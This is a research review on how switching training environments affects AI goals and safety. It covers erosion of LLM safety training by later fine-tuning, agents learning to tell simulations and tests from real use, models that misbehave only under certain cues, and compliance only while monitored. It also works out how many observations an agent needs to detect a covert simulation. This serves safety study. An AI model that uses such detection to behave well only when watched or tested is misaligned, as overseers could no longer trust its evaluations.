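Suppose a CoinRun agent that runs to the right trains on 1,000 levels, 20 of which have the coin in a random place. At the rate found in the follow-up experiment, it picks up the coin in about 12 of those 20 levels and misses it in the other 8. If an overseer stops the agent each time it runs past a coin, and the software deletes those attempts, the data loses all 8 misses, which were the evidence that running to the right is the wrong goal. If the overseer instead stopped 8 attempts at random, all 8 misses would probably stay in the data.

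The switching rate alone will probably predict an agent's goal poorly. If designers choose the switches, the agent's goal should improve as a larger share of environments distinguishes the intended goal from alternatives, provided the reward in those environments is correct. If the agent's mistakes trigger the switches, any distortion of its goal should depend on how closely interruptions follow those mistakes and how the software uses the data. In that case, more frequent interruptions could make the goal worse, even if they expose the agent to more environments. Nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of switch at the same rate.

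Overseers may be able to use interruptions to find useful training environments. An operator who stops a robot has probably found a situation with high regret, where the robot scores far below the best possible score, without having to calculate that best score. Overseers could then recreate the situation in a simulation, where the robot can safely finish what it was doing and receive the correct reward. The robot should practise there whether or not it repeats the mistake, so that it can't avoid the training by avoiding the operator.

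## Does a language model's safety training survive a change of environment?

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers to make the model more likely to produce the better one, and reinforcement learning rewards the model's own attempts, for instance with a reward of 1 for each maths problem it solves. During these later stages, developers also teach the model to behave safely, for example, to refuse to help someone build a weapon. A hospital or law firm that adopts the model may then train it again on its own material.

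Each training stage is an environment switch, because the weights carry over while the source of the model's observations and rewards changes. Sun, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) that the training objective often changes along with the data, whereas most research on continual learning changes only the data. But a model goes through a few long stages rather than hundreds of short ones. The experiments below involve at most five switches after the original safety training, and none varies how often the switches happen.

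### Harmless training can wear safety away

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained the chat model Llama-2-7B on five subjects in turn, with about 5,000 examples of each. They scored its safety out of 100 by combining its refusals of harmful requests, its truthfulness and its freedom from social bias. The score fell from 91.4 before this training to 78.3 after medicine, 61.5 after law, 43.6 after code, 32.7 after finance and 24.9 after science.

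Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tested whether the order of training tasks affects a model's safety. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B to write code, summarise German text and answer science questions, in all six orders. Their main measure was the attack success rate, the share of 240 harmful requests that a model carried out. It rose in every order, on average from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama.

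Llama's final attack success rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1%, and it was highest when science questions came last. The same science training raised the rate only to 10.4% when it came first, so the damage from a stage depends on what the model learned before it. In all four runs that ended with code, the rate fell during that last stage, though never to its original level. Guo and colleagues, by contrast, found that order hardly mattered for medicine, law and code, with final scores between 40.5 and 44.9 in all six orders.

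Safety also declined without a change of task. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado split the code examples into three parts and trained on them one after another, the attack success rate rose by 17.5 points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama. These runs used a third as much data as the mixed ones, so they don't show how much of the damage in the mixed runs came from switching tasks. A fair comparison would need a model trained on code alone for as long as the mixed models.

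### Safety that lasted through later training

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) reports that most of the safety training survived in models that act through software tools, where Plaut had expected the same erosion.

The experiment used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which one language model acts as the agent and another simulates the results of its actions. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, the user asks to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't give the amount. In another, the agent has to free up disk space without deleting important files. An evaluating model gives each attempt separate scores from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness.

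Plaut tested four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Mistral NeMo and Phi 4. All four had already received safety training from their developers, but they scored only 1.4 to 1.7 for safety on these tasks, which suggests that a model can be safe in one setting but not another. The models tended to act at the first opportunity. When given the request about the drug, Qwen guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record.

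The models weren't safe to begin with, so Plaut first had to make them safe. He used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training that makes the better attempt in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. Plaut collected 3,888 attempts from 27 models and paired attempts whose scores differed by at least two points. Some models trained on safety and then helpfulness, some in the reverse order, some on only one of the two, and some on both together. Plaut used half the tasks for training and half for testing, and scored each final model with a different evaluator from the one used to train it. After safety training, Qwen asked the user to confirm the new dose.

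To measure how much of the safety training survived, Plaut compared three versions of each model. If *S* stands for safety training, *H* for helpfulness training and *S*,*H* for the two in that order, then

$$\text{Persist}(S)=\frac{\text{Safety}(S,H)-\text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S)-\text{Safety}(H)}$$

Suppose a model scores 2.5 for safety after safety training alone, 1.5 after helpfulness training alone, and 2.34 after both, in that order. Its persistence is (2.34 − 1.5)/(2.5 − 1.5), or 0.84. A persistence of 0 would mean that helpfulness training had erased the safety gains, and 1 would mean that it had left them intact.

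Persistence averaged 84% at both training strengths that Plaut tried. Individual results ranged from 64% to 105%, and the figure above 100% was probably noise. When the order was reversed, only 11% of the helpfulness gains survived safety training at one strength and 4% at the other.

Across all the training methods, models that kept larger safety gains lost more helpfulness, and a linear fit explained 77% of the variation. Training on both measures at once produced the same tradeoff. Better behaviour was possible, since GPT-5.1 scored above 2.5 on both measures and its attempts were in the training data. But the combined training had far fewer usable pairs, which may be why it didn't do better.

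Plaut can't rule out that the helpfulness training was simply weak. Each stage kept the model close to where it started that stage, but this constraint applied equally to safety training, which changed the models much more. The experiment also covers only one benchmark, one training method and four fairly small models.

### Why the findings differ

The erosion studies mostly test whether a model refuses harmful requests. Guo and colleagues note that this kind of safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer, so later training can easily undo it. Plaut's agents instead had to handle legitimate requests carefully, looking up records or asking questions over several steps.

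Using a model as an agent doesn't by itself preserve its safety training. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) found that training models on agent tasks made them more likely to carry out harmful requests and less likely to refuse them. The important difference may therefore be between refusing a bad request and carrying out a good one safely.

Overlap between training stages probably matters too. A model that trains on medical questions gets a lot of practice at answering and none at refusing. In Plaut's experiment, both stages used the same kinds of task, and Plaut suggests that a model trained for safety may already have been close to a good policy for helpfulness.

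How Plaut built the training pairs fits this explanation. An agent that notices a missing detail and offers the user clear options typically scores 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness. The scores in a pair had to differ by at least two points, so an attempt that scored 2 could never be the worse one, because the better one would have needed a 4, which wasn't a possible score. Helpfulness training therefore never directly discouraged this kind of caution. Safety training did discourage rash action, which typically scores 3 for helpfulness but only 0 or 1 for safety. This difference could explain why safety lasted and helpfulness didn't. It also resembles the blocking in Brown and Young's mazes, where a new stage changed little if the agent's old behaviour already earned the reward.

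If this is right, safety training should last longest when the safe behaviour also earns reasonably high reward in the next environment. A warehouse robot that has learned to check before lifting a box would probably keep checking in a job that rewards undamaged goods, but perhaps not in one that rewards only speed.

### Learning from the model's own answers

How a model learns in the new environment also affects what it keeps from earlier training. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on three tasks, then tested the models on other tasks, including two safety tests. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points. A negative loss means the model improved.

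| Task trained on | Supervised: gain on task | Supervised: average loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain on task | Reinforcement: average loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the source of the training answers. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it has just produced, so updates mostly strengthen what it already sometimes does. Supervised fine-tuning can pull it towards answers it would hardly ever give. Reinforcement learning still caused little forgetting when the researchers used a simpler algorithm, and in most cases when they removed the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. Supervised fine-tuning caused much less forgetting when the model generated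 new training answers at the start of each pass through the data.

*RL's Razor*, which linked forgetting to the shift in a model's output probabilities, supports this explanation. It reports that, in a small image-recognition task, supervised training on the correct answers closest to the model's existing behaviour caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. However, Chen and colleagues found only a moderate correlation of 0.52 between the size of the shift and forgetting, and in their simulations reinforcement learning also caused forgetting when the new task was very far from what the model already did.

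Training on correct examples can also do harm. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows, for a simple classifier, that imitating the style of correct answers can disturb what the model learned earlier about their meaning. In contrast, *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports negligible loss of instruction-following after reinforcement learning.

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. On five sets of harmful prompts, the trained models were as safe as before or safer. Cho and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified mathematical model, this training leaves safety unchanged if success and safety are statistically independent. The training makes successful answers more likely. Suppose half of a model's answers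 succeed, and 80% of both the successful and the unsuccessful answers are safe. Making the successful ones more likely leaves safety at 80%. But if only 60% of the successful answers are safe, and all of the unsuccessful ones are, safety falls from 80% towards 60%.

Success and safety may not be independent when a model learns to use tools. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) examines models that learned to search the web through reinforcement learning. They usually turned harmful requests into harmless searches. But when a simple trigger made them search before they could refuse, the safety of their searches fell by up to 68.6% compared with the original models. A habit of searching first might earn more reward in training while also making refusals less likely.

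### Replaying safety examples

Developers can also protect earlier training directly. The simplest method is replay, which mixes examples from an earlier stage into the current one. It resembles very frequent switching, because the model returns to its old environment for a few examples at a time.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added the same 500 safety examples to the 5,000 examples of each new task. The safety examples comprised 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests that sounded dangerous, with helpful answers. The researchers used them in two ways. One was to train the model to give the supplied answers. The other, called distillation, was to keep the model's predictions on these examples close to the original model's. The table gives averages over three of the six orders.

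| Training | Mistral: harmful requests carried out | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful requests carried out | Llama: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| New tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| With supplied answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| With distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| With both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

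Distillation mostly preserved the original model's behavior, including its faults. Training on the supplied answers made Mistral far safer than it was at the start, but it refused two thirds of the harmless requests in a deliberately difficult test. Scores on the new tasks were similar in every condition, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed this change. In another test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, Mistral refused 11 to 15 points fewer of the harmless requests and carried out 1 to 6 points more of the harmful ones. Using both methods kept the attack success rate below its original level in all six task orders.

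Preserving a model's internal workings didn't guarantee safer behaviour either. The researchers tracked a pattern of network activity associated with refusal. In Mistral, distillation left this pattern almost unchanged, while training on supplied answers changed it considerably. Yet the model trained on supplied answers carried out far fewer harmful requests than the distilled one.

Replay worked less well for Guo and colleagues. They made safety examples 10% of each subject's training data, a share close to Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's, but their score still fell from 91.4 to 64.8 after three subjects. The score also covers truthfulness and social bias, and examples of refusals may do little to maintain performance on those.

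### Blocking or avoiding harmful updates

Guo and colleagues' own method, SafeAnchor, removes the part of each update that would interfere with safety. It uses 500 safety examples to find the directions in which changes to the weights most affect safe behaviour. About eight directions per layer capture 90% of the effect. If the columns of *V* are these directions and *g* is the update that the new task calls for, the method applies

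$$\tilde g = g - VV^{\top}g$$

If a model had two weights and the protected direction lay along the first, an update of (3, 4) would become (0, 4). The model can still learn the new task, but only through changes that shouldn't affect safety. The method relaxes this rule in layers that matter less for safety, and it penalises changes in the model's responses to the safety examples. After each subject, it recalculates the protected directions and tests the model. If safety has dropped by more than 5%, it runs a short period of replay.

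After three subjects, the safety score was 85.2, compared with 43.6 for ordinary training. The model kept 93.2% of its original score, but this percentage isn't comparable to Plaut's persistence, which uses a different baseline. The model did almost as well on the new subjects as an unprotected one. After five subjects its safety score was 81.6, a loss of about two points per subject. If that rate continued, twenty switches would lower the score by about 40 points, but nobody has tested a sequence that long.

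Sun and colleagues instead use projection to protect general abilities during safety training. A loss of safety in one stage and a loss of ability in another can therefore both occur because two tasks require changes to the same weights.

A third approach is to leave out the examples that most damage safety training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured each example's gradient, which indicates how strongly the example pushes the model to change. The largest gradients tended to come from examples with very short answers, where a safety-trained model would normally write at length. Training on these examples moved the model back towards its behaviour before safety training.

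Their method sets aside examples with unusually high or low error in each batch of training data, then trains on the 20% of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median. They tested it on four tasks in sequence: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table gives the average attack success rate across the four stages.

| Model | Ordinary training | Randomly chosen examples | Examples with moderate gradients |
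|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

Choosing examples at random helped much less, so the benefit didn't come merely from using less data. When Bach and colleagues kept every example but capped the size of the gradients, the rate for Qwen 2.5 was still 31.2%, so the benefit didn't come just from avoiding large updates either. The method needs no safety examples, but it takes about 51% more computation. It may work for the same reason that models forget less when they learn from their own answers, since in both cases the training examples stay close to what the model already does.

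### Agents that keep learning after release

In all these experiments, researchers chose the training data. An agent that continues to learn after release would get much of its data from whatever work people give it. The 2026 essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that such an agent's goals could change in at least three ways.

The first is that developers lose control over what the agent's training teaches it. Before release, they can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour. Afterwards, the agent learns to do well at its job, and some jobs reward bad behaviour. The essay compares this to people who become less honest about their time when they bill by the hour, or more manipulative when they work in sales. An overseer who reassigns an agent also changes which of these pressures it faces. The essay suggests that developers could regularly repeat some of the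 training that shaped the agent's character.

The second is *value systematisation*, a term from Richard Ngo. An agent may come to treat its values as special cases of one simpler, broader value, much as some people start from ordinary moral intuitions and become utilitarians. This could be prompted by conflicts between goals, such as when an agent that wants to be both helpful and honest has to decide which matters more, or by an unfamiliar situation in which nobody has said what they want. If the agent can save its conclusions, they will affect its later work. The essay acknowledges that researchers disagree about whether agents would reflect on their goals in this way.

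Third, goals could spread between copies of an agent that share memories or weight updates. The researcher Alex Mallen argues that a desire for long-term influence is especially likely to spread, because it gives a copy a reason to shape what later copies want. One copy could acquire a bad goal while working, make it more general through reflection and then pass it on.

The fine-tuning experiments give some support to the first of these, since they show that training on harmless tasks can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. But they measured refusals and careful behaviour, not goals. A model that complies with harmful requests more often may have learned only a habit of answering, with no change in its goals.

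How far an agent's goals could change depends partly on how it learns. The essay calls updates *unbounded* if they can take the agent arbitrarily far from the version that developers tested before release. It also matters whether people can read the updates. If an agent learns by writing notes, its overseers can look for signs of a new goal and delete the notes that contain it. They usually can't do this with changes to its weights. The essay therefore considers unbounded, unreadable updates the most dangerous, although it describes both properties as matters of degree. Readable notes are also risky, because an agent could copy them to a new agent much more easily than it could copy its weights.

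## When does an agent learn a separate behaviour for each environment?

If a robot is rewarded for speed in a warehouse and for keeping clear of people in a simulation, it may settle on a compromise or keep overwriting one habit with the other. But if it can tell the two environments apart, it can earn more reward with a conditional policy, passing people closely in the warehouse and keeping well clear of them in the simulation. To tell the environments apart, it needs a cue, which is anything it can observe that differs between them.

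### One state with two demands

*Same State, Different Task* (Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ordinary forgetting from the conflict that arises when two tasks require different answers to the same input. In one experiment, every picture contained two digits. A network learned to name the top-left digit and then the bottom-right one. It lost almost all of its ability to name the top-left digit, even with standard methods for preventing forgetting. Protecting old weights can't help if the network can give only one answer per picture and each task needs a different one.

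They found a similar problem in an agent that controlled a pendulum. One task rewarded it for holding the pendulum at +90 degrees and the other at −90 degrees, and training switched tasks every 20,000 steps. An agent that stored its experience of both tasks in one memory learned to hold the pendulum at 0 degrees, which worked poorly for both. Its memory contained the same positions and actions with different rewards, so it learned a mixture of the two tasks.

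Kessler and colleagues' solution was a network with shared early layers and a separate output layer, or head, for each task. They told the agent about switches during training but not during tests. In tests, the agent tried different heads and favoured the one that best predicted the rewards it received. On the pendulum, it did almost as well as an agent that knew the task. On five small mazes, it scored 0.59, compared with 0.85 for an agent that knew which maze it was in and 0.01 for the agent with one shared memory. Picking the head that predicted the most reward worked badly, presumably because a high prediction is weak evidence of which task the agent is facing.

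### How an agent works out where it is

Suppose a robot starts with even odds between the simulation and the warehouse, and each observation is 1.2 times as likely in the simulation, perhaps because boxes slide slightly further there. After *n* observations, the odds are 1.2^*n* to 1 in favour of the simulation. The robot is therefore 99% sure after 26 observations, which take less than three seconds at ten observations a second.

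This assumes that every observation points the same way. A more realistic cue might appear in 6 of every 11 observations in the simulation and 5 of every 11 in the warehouse. Seeing it multiplies the odds by 1.2, and not seeing it divides them by 1.2. Most observations then cancel out, and the robot needs about 280 to become 99% sure. An agent can therefore recognise an imperfect simulation from differences that are each far too small to be conclusive. For a stop button to move the agent into a simulation secretly, the simulation would have to be free of such differences, or the visits would have to be very short.

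The robot should also allow for the possibility that someone has just moved it. Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, derived the best way to do this when the chance of a switch, *H*, is the same at every step. If *o* is the current odds and the new observation favours one environment by *k* to 1, the updated odds are

$$o_{\text{new}}=k\cdot\frac{(1-H)\,o+H}{H\,o+(1-H)}$$

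The fraction pulls the odds back towards even before the agent uses each observation. This limits how confident the agent can become, however long it stays in one place. The table applies the rule to observations that all favour the agent's true environment by 1.2 to 1. The last column shows the number that controls how closely the robot passes people, which should be +1 in the warehouse and −1 in the simulation. To minimise its expected squared error when it is in the warehouse with probability *p*, the robot should set this number to 2*p* − 1.

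| Expected chance of a switch per step | Highest confidence | Observations needed to change its mind after a switch | Setting when most confident of the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 99% | 22 | 0.98 |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 13 | 0.90 |
| 1 in 10 | 70% | 3 | 0.40 |

When cues are weak, frequent switching pushes even a perfectly rational agent back towards a compromise between behaviours. If switches are rare, the agent can commit to one behaviour, but it takes longer to notice a change. With a strong cue, the switching rate hardly matters. Suppose an agent expects a switch on one step in ten and is almost certain it is in the warehouse. A single observation that is 1,000 times as likely in the simulation can make it 99% confident that it is now in the simulation.

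Glaze and colleagues found that people adjust to the switching rate too, though imperfectly. Neural networks can also learn to do this. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, 2023) trained networks to predict strings of zeros and ones whose statistics changed at unmarked points. After training, with their weights fixed, the networks predicted about as well as the best possible method.

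The researchers also proved that a model without memory can't do this in general, however large it is. It can respond to a cue in its current input, but it can't add up weak evidence over time. The timing of switches can also be a cue, because a network can learn to predict switches that come at regular intervals. For example, a robot that enters a simulation at noon every day may need only a clock to identify its environment.

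### Simulation and reality in one policy

Robots trained on both simulated and real data learn to distinguish the two. In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) taught a robot arm to push a T-shaped block into position by imitating demonstrations. With 50 real demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 10 of 20 attempts. The best mixture of real and simulated demonstrations raised this to 19.

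The researchers then trained simple classifiers to identify the environment from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were right every time at the layer that encodes the robot's observations, which is unsurprising because the simulated images looked different. They were still right 74% to 93% of the time at the last stage before the network chose its actions, although the network could have discarded this information by then.

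Wei and colleagues investigated why with two simulations, one standing in for reality. Making the simulations look identical helped the robot when their physics matched but reduced its success when the physics differed. In the second case, adding an explicit label for the environment restored the robot's success. The policy benefited from telling the environments apart only when they required different actions.

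This suggests that better graphics won't keep an agent from recognising a simulation if its physics or rewards differ from the real ones, because training then gives the agent a reason to look for other cues. It also shows that rapid switching doesn't force the agent into one compromise behaviour for both environments when the cue is clear. The policy learned distinct behaviours even though each training example came at random from one of the two sources, which is about as fast as switching can get.

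The robot's behaviours in simulation and in the real world were not completely separate. In the real world, it relied mostly on real demonstrations, even when it had ten times as many simulated ones, but it seemed to use the simulated ones in situations the real ones didn't cover. This improved its performance in these experiments, but it also means that a habit from the simulation could appear in the warehouse in situations that real training had missed. The experiments measured how well the robot imitated actions, not what it was pursuing.

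### Longer phases can help an agent divide its knowledge

Some networks develop separate behaviours without any label or visible cue, by using their recent errors to identify the current task. In *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024) studied a network with two sets of weights, each scaled by its own gate. The gates learned faster than the weights, and a penalty kept the gates' total activity near a fixed level.

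At first, each new task overwrote both sets of weights. But one set usually fitted the current task slightly better, so its gate opened wider and it learned more from that task than the other set did. Over several switches, each set specialised in one task. The network could then adapt to a switch by changing its gates, with almost no change to its weights. An otherwise identical network without fast, bounded gates kept overwriting what it had learned.

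Sandbrink and colleagues found that longer phases produced more specialisation when total training time was held fixed, but in most of the experiments on forgetting, agents forgot less when phases were short. These findings are compatible because an agent that uses the same weights for everything must return to each task often to avoid forgetting it, whereas one that can divide its weights needs phases long enough for one part to become better at the current task than the others. Sandbrink and colleagues studied mainly small linear networks, with one demonstration on handwritten digits, so it's unclear which pattern a large agent would follow.

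### Repairs that work only in some settings

If a model behaves differently in different settings, safety training in one may leave its behaviour in another unchanged. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported such a case in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). Models that had learned to exploit flaws in how their work was graded began to misbehave in other ways. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated the misbehaviour in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the models acted as agents.

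Dubiński and colleagues studied the problem in models trained to write insecure code. Such training often makes a model give harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. They tried to prevent this in GPT-4o by mixing the code with ordinary helpful conversations, or by training on the conversations afterwards. They then asked the model general questions, either normally or with an instruction to write the answer as Python text, a format that resembled the coding examples.

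| Training | Misaligned answers, normal format | Misaligned answers, code-like format |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture with 20% insecure code | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mixture with 90% insecure code | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 conversations | close to 0% | 0.41% |

When the cue was present, the model misbehaved far more after training on the mixture than after the two separate stages. Mixing resembles very frequent switching, so the model kept practising both behaviours, each with its own cue. In the separate stages, the last phase contained only good examples, which seem to have overwritten most of the bad behaviour in both formats. These experiments are only weak evidence about the switching rate, because Dubiński and colleagues didn't design them to be compared with each other.

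The cue can be only loosely related to the bad behaviour. The researchers trained another model on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that makes a bad behaviour seem acceptable, so that the model is less likely to show it when the instruction is absent. This often worked in ordinary tests, but similarly worded instructions could bring the behaviour back, even if they meant the opposite. The problem was smaller when GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers instead of another model's. With the original instruction present, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when it learned from the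 other model.

A model can also be safe in one setting and unsafe in another without having learned any such cue. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that current safety training concentrates on short interactions and does little to shape behaviour over long ones. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compares learners that imitate a safe teacher with learners that imitate one who ignores safety. Both kinds learned the training tasks about equally easily, but the safe teacher's behaviour was considerably harder to generalize to new tasks. The paper suggests this is because the safe way to do a task depends on the task in complicated ways. An agent may therefore behave badly in a new job simply because it never learned how to do that job safely.

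### Does training teach models to recognise tests?

A test is also an environment, and a model may learn to distinguish it from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that a simple measure of internal activity could partly separate test questions from real conversations in all six open models it examined. In one family of models, the distinction was already present after pretraining, became clearer during supervised fine-tuning and then remained stable. The test questions also differed from the conversations in subject and style, so the measure may have partly detected those differences.

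The internal signal was only weakly related to whether a model mentioned being tested, and at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of it. Overseers therefore can't conclude from a model's silence that it hasn't recognised a test.

How often models mention being tested also changes with training. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) found in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* that during pretraining, the model hardly ever mentioned being tested. Mentions became common in supervised fine-tuning, dropped sharply after preference training and rose again during reinforcement learning. The first rise was probably mostly imitation, since 21% of the example answers they checked contained such mentions.

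Imitation explains the later rise less well. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya describe a similar rise in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog. During reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, the rate at which a model said it recognised alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training included no alignment tasks. They suggest that thinking about how a task is graded may help a model earn reward in general. None of these studies varied how often training switched environments, so they don't show whether frequent switches make recognition more likely.

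### One goal or two?

An agent can behave differently in each environment while keeping the same goal. Suppose one robot drives fast in a simulation because nobody there can get hurt, and slowly in the warehouse because people can. Its goal in both places may be to deliver boxes quickly without injuring anyone. Another robot has learned to drive slowly only on grey floors, because the warehouse floor is grey and the simulated one is blue. The two robots behave identically throughout training.

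To distinguish them, overseers could lay a blue floor in the real warehouse, with safeguards in place, and give the robot plenty of evidence that the people are real. The robot will need many observations because a blue floor has been good evidence of a simulation in the past. If the floor makes it 99% sure that it is in the simulation, it needs 26 observations that each favour the warehouse by 1.2 to 1 to reach about even odds, and 51 to become 99% sure that it is in the warehouse. If it still drives fast after many more observations, it is probably responding to the floor or failing to use the evidence, rather than applying a concern for people to the facts.

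Language models seem capable of responding to the facts of their situation, but also to the surface wording of an instruction. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) studies models trained on tasks where breaking a rule can earn more reward. Their learned safety behaviour adapted when the researchers expanded what the models were authorised to do, and it carried over to new wording, as we would expect if the models were tracking the facts. Dubiński and colleagues' models, by contrast, sometimes misbehaved after an instruction that resembled the training one but meant the opposite.

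An agent with one consistent goal can still be unsafe, because how it pursues that goal may depend on whether anyone is watching. Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *Training Natural Schemers*, point out that if training rewards a model only while it is monitored, a model that complies only under oversight earns the same reward as one that always complies.

Comparing the agent with its uninterrupted twin can also miss the difference. A robot that has learned separate behaviours for the warehouse and the simulation may act exactly like a twin that trained only in the warehouse, as long as both stay there. In a new building with a blue floor, the twin can only use its warehouse behaviour, but the other robot has to choose between two. Kessler and colleagues' agent faced this kind of choice in unfamiliar mazes. When none of its heads predicted the rewards well, it picked among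 them more or less at random.

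## How could the distortion be measured?

A switched agent may act just like an otherwise identical, uninterrupted agent in environments where both trained, so an experiment on switching has to test them in environments where neither trained. It also has to vary the switching rate while keeping everything else the same.

The nearest precedent varied the rate of switching but tested only performance. Baker, New and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems*, describe an agent that learned three driving tasks, each in two versions, in a simulator. In 33 runs, it got all its practice on a task in one long block. In another 30, it got the same amount in shorter blocks, shuffled with blocks of the other tasks. Its performance averaged 2.49 times that of a single-task specialist in the long-block runs and 1.85 times in the short-block runs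 (p = 0.038). This was one of five measures, and the difference would not be statistically significant after the usual correction for testing all five.

The result still conflicts with Nisioti and colleagues' finding that agents forget less when phases are short. One explanation Baker and colleagues offer is that their agent strongly protected its existing skills, even those it had learned poorly in short blocks. When they cut one form of this protection to a tenth, relative performance with short blocks rose from 1.57 to 2.07 in 15 matched runs. The effect of the switching rate may therefore depend on how an agent guards against forgetting, so an experiment should keep that method fixed too.

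### Twins that differ only in switching rate

Mazes like those of Brown and Young would suit a first experiment, because agents train quickly there and make measurable choices between objects. Suppose one environment rewards a red cross and the other a red ring. Every agent starts from the same network and trains for 3 million steps in each environment, in alternating phases that begin with the cross. All agents then train for another 300,000 steps on the cross. Only the length of the phases differs:

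| Steps per phase | Switches in total |
|---|---|
| 3,000,000 | 2 |
| 300,000 | 20 |
| 30,000 | 200 |
| 3,000 | 2,000 |

Under Brown and Young's projection model, agents with two switches should value crosses at 0.38 and rings at 0.25, while agents with many switches should value both at about 0.33. This assumes that all features gain value equally easily and that the last phase is long enough. Given a choice between a black cross and a black ring, agents with two switches should therefore lean towards the cross, and agents with many switches should have no preference.

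The shared final phase reduces the effect of recency but may not remove it. Just before that phase, the slowest switchers have spent 3 million steps on rings, while the fastest have been practising both objects. Experimenters should test the agents several times during the final phase and extend it for some of them. If the difference between fast and slow switchers keeps shrinking, it reflects recent training, but if it levels off, it is more likely to last. Half the agents should also train with the two environments swapped, in case crosses are easier to learn.

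No single uninterrupted twin can match the switched agents in both total training and practice with crosses, so the experiment needs two kinds. A twin that trains only on crosses for 6.3 million steps has the same total training but almost twice as much practice with crosses. One that stops after 3.3 million steps has the same practice with crosses but less total training. Comparing the switched agents with either twin also includes the effect of having trained on rings at all. Comparing the four switching rates with each other removes that effect, because every agent has the same amount of data from each environment.

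### Changing one feature of the switches at a time

Further sets of agents can show which features of a switch matter. In each comparison, the average switching rate stays the same.

| What differs between the agents | What the comparison isolates | Result that would count against distortion from this source |
|---|---|---|
| Switches come at regular or random times | Learning to anticipate a switch | The agents act alike just before a switch and in later tests |
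| A coloured border shows which environment is active, or never changes | Learning a separate behaviour for each environment | Swapping the border in a test doesn't change the agent's choices |
| Updates continue or stop during ring phases | Learning from what happens during a switch | The agents make the same choices either way |
| An agent's own mistakes trigger its switches, or another agent's mistakes do | Learning to influence when switches happen | The agents make the same choices either way |

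The border comparison needs mazes that contain both objects, with only one rewarded. Otherwise the agent can tell which environment it is in from the object alone.

Stopping updates during ring phases also reduces total learning, so an agent trained this way should be compared with the twin that trained on crosses for 3.3 million steps. In mazes that restart each episode, the two should differ only by chance, and a larger gap would suggest a software fault. In a warehouse, where an operator may leave the robot somewhere new, a gap could also come from the situations the robot faces after the switch.

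For the last comparison, experimenters can borrow the yoked control from animal psychology. They record the steps at which one agent's mistakes trigger a switch, then switch a second agent at the same steps, whatever it is doing. Only the first agent can affect when the switches happen. Luo and colleagues' comparison of well-timed and random interventions lacked this control.

### Measuring the policy

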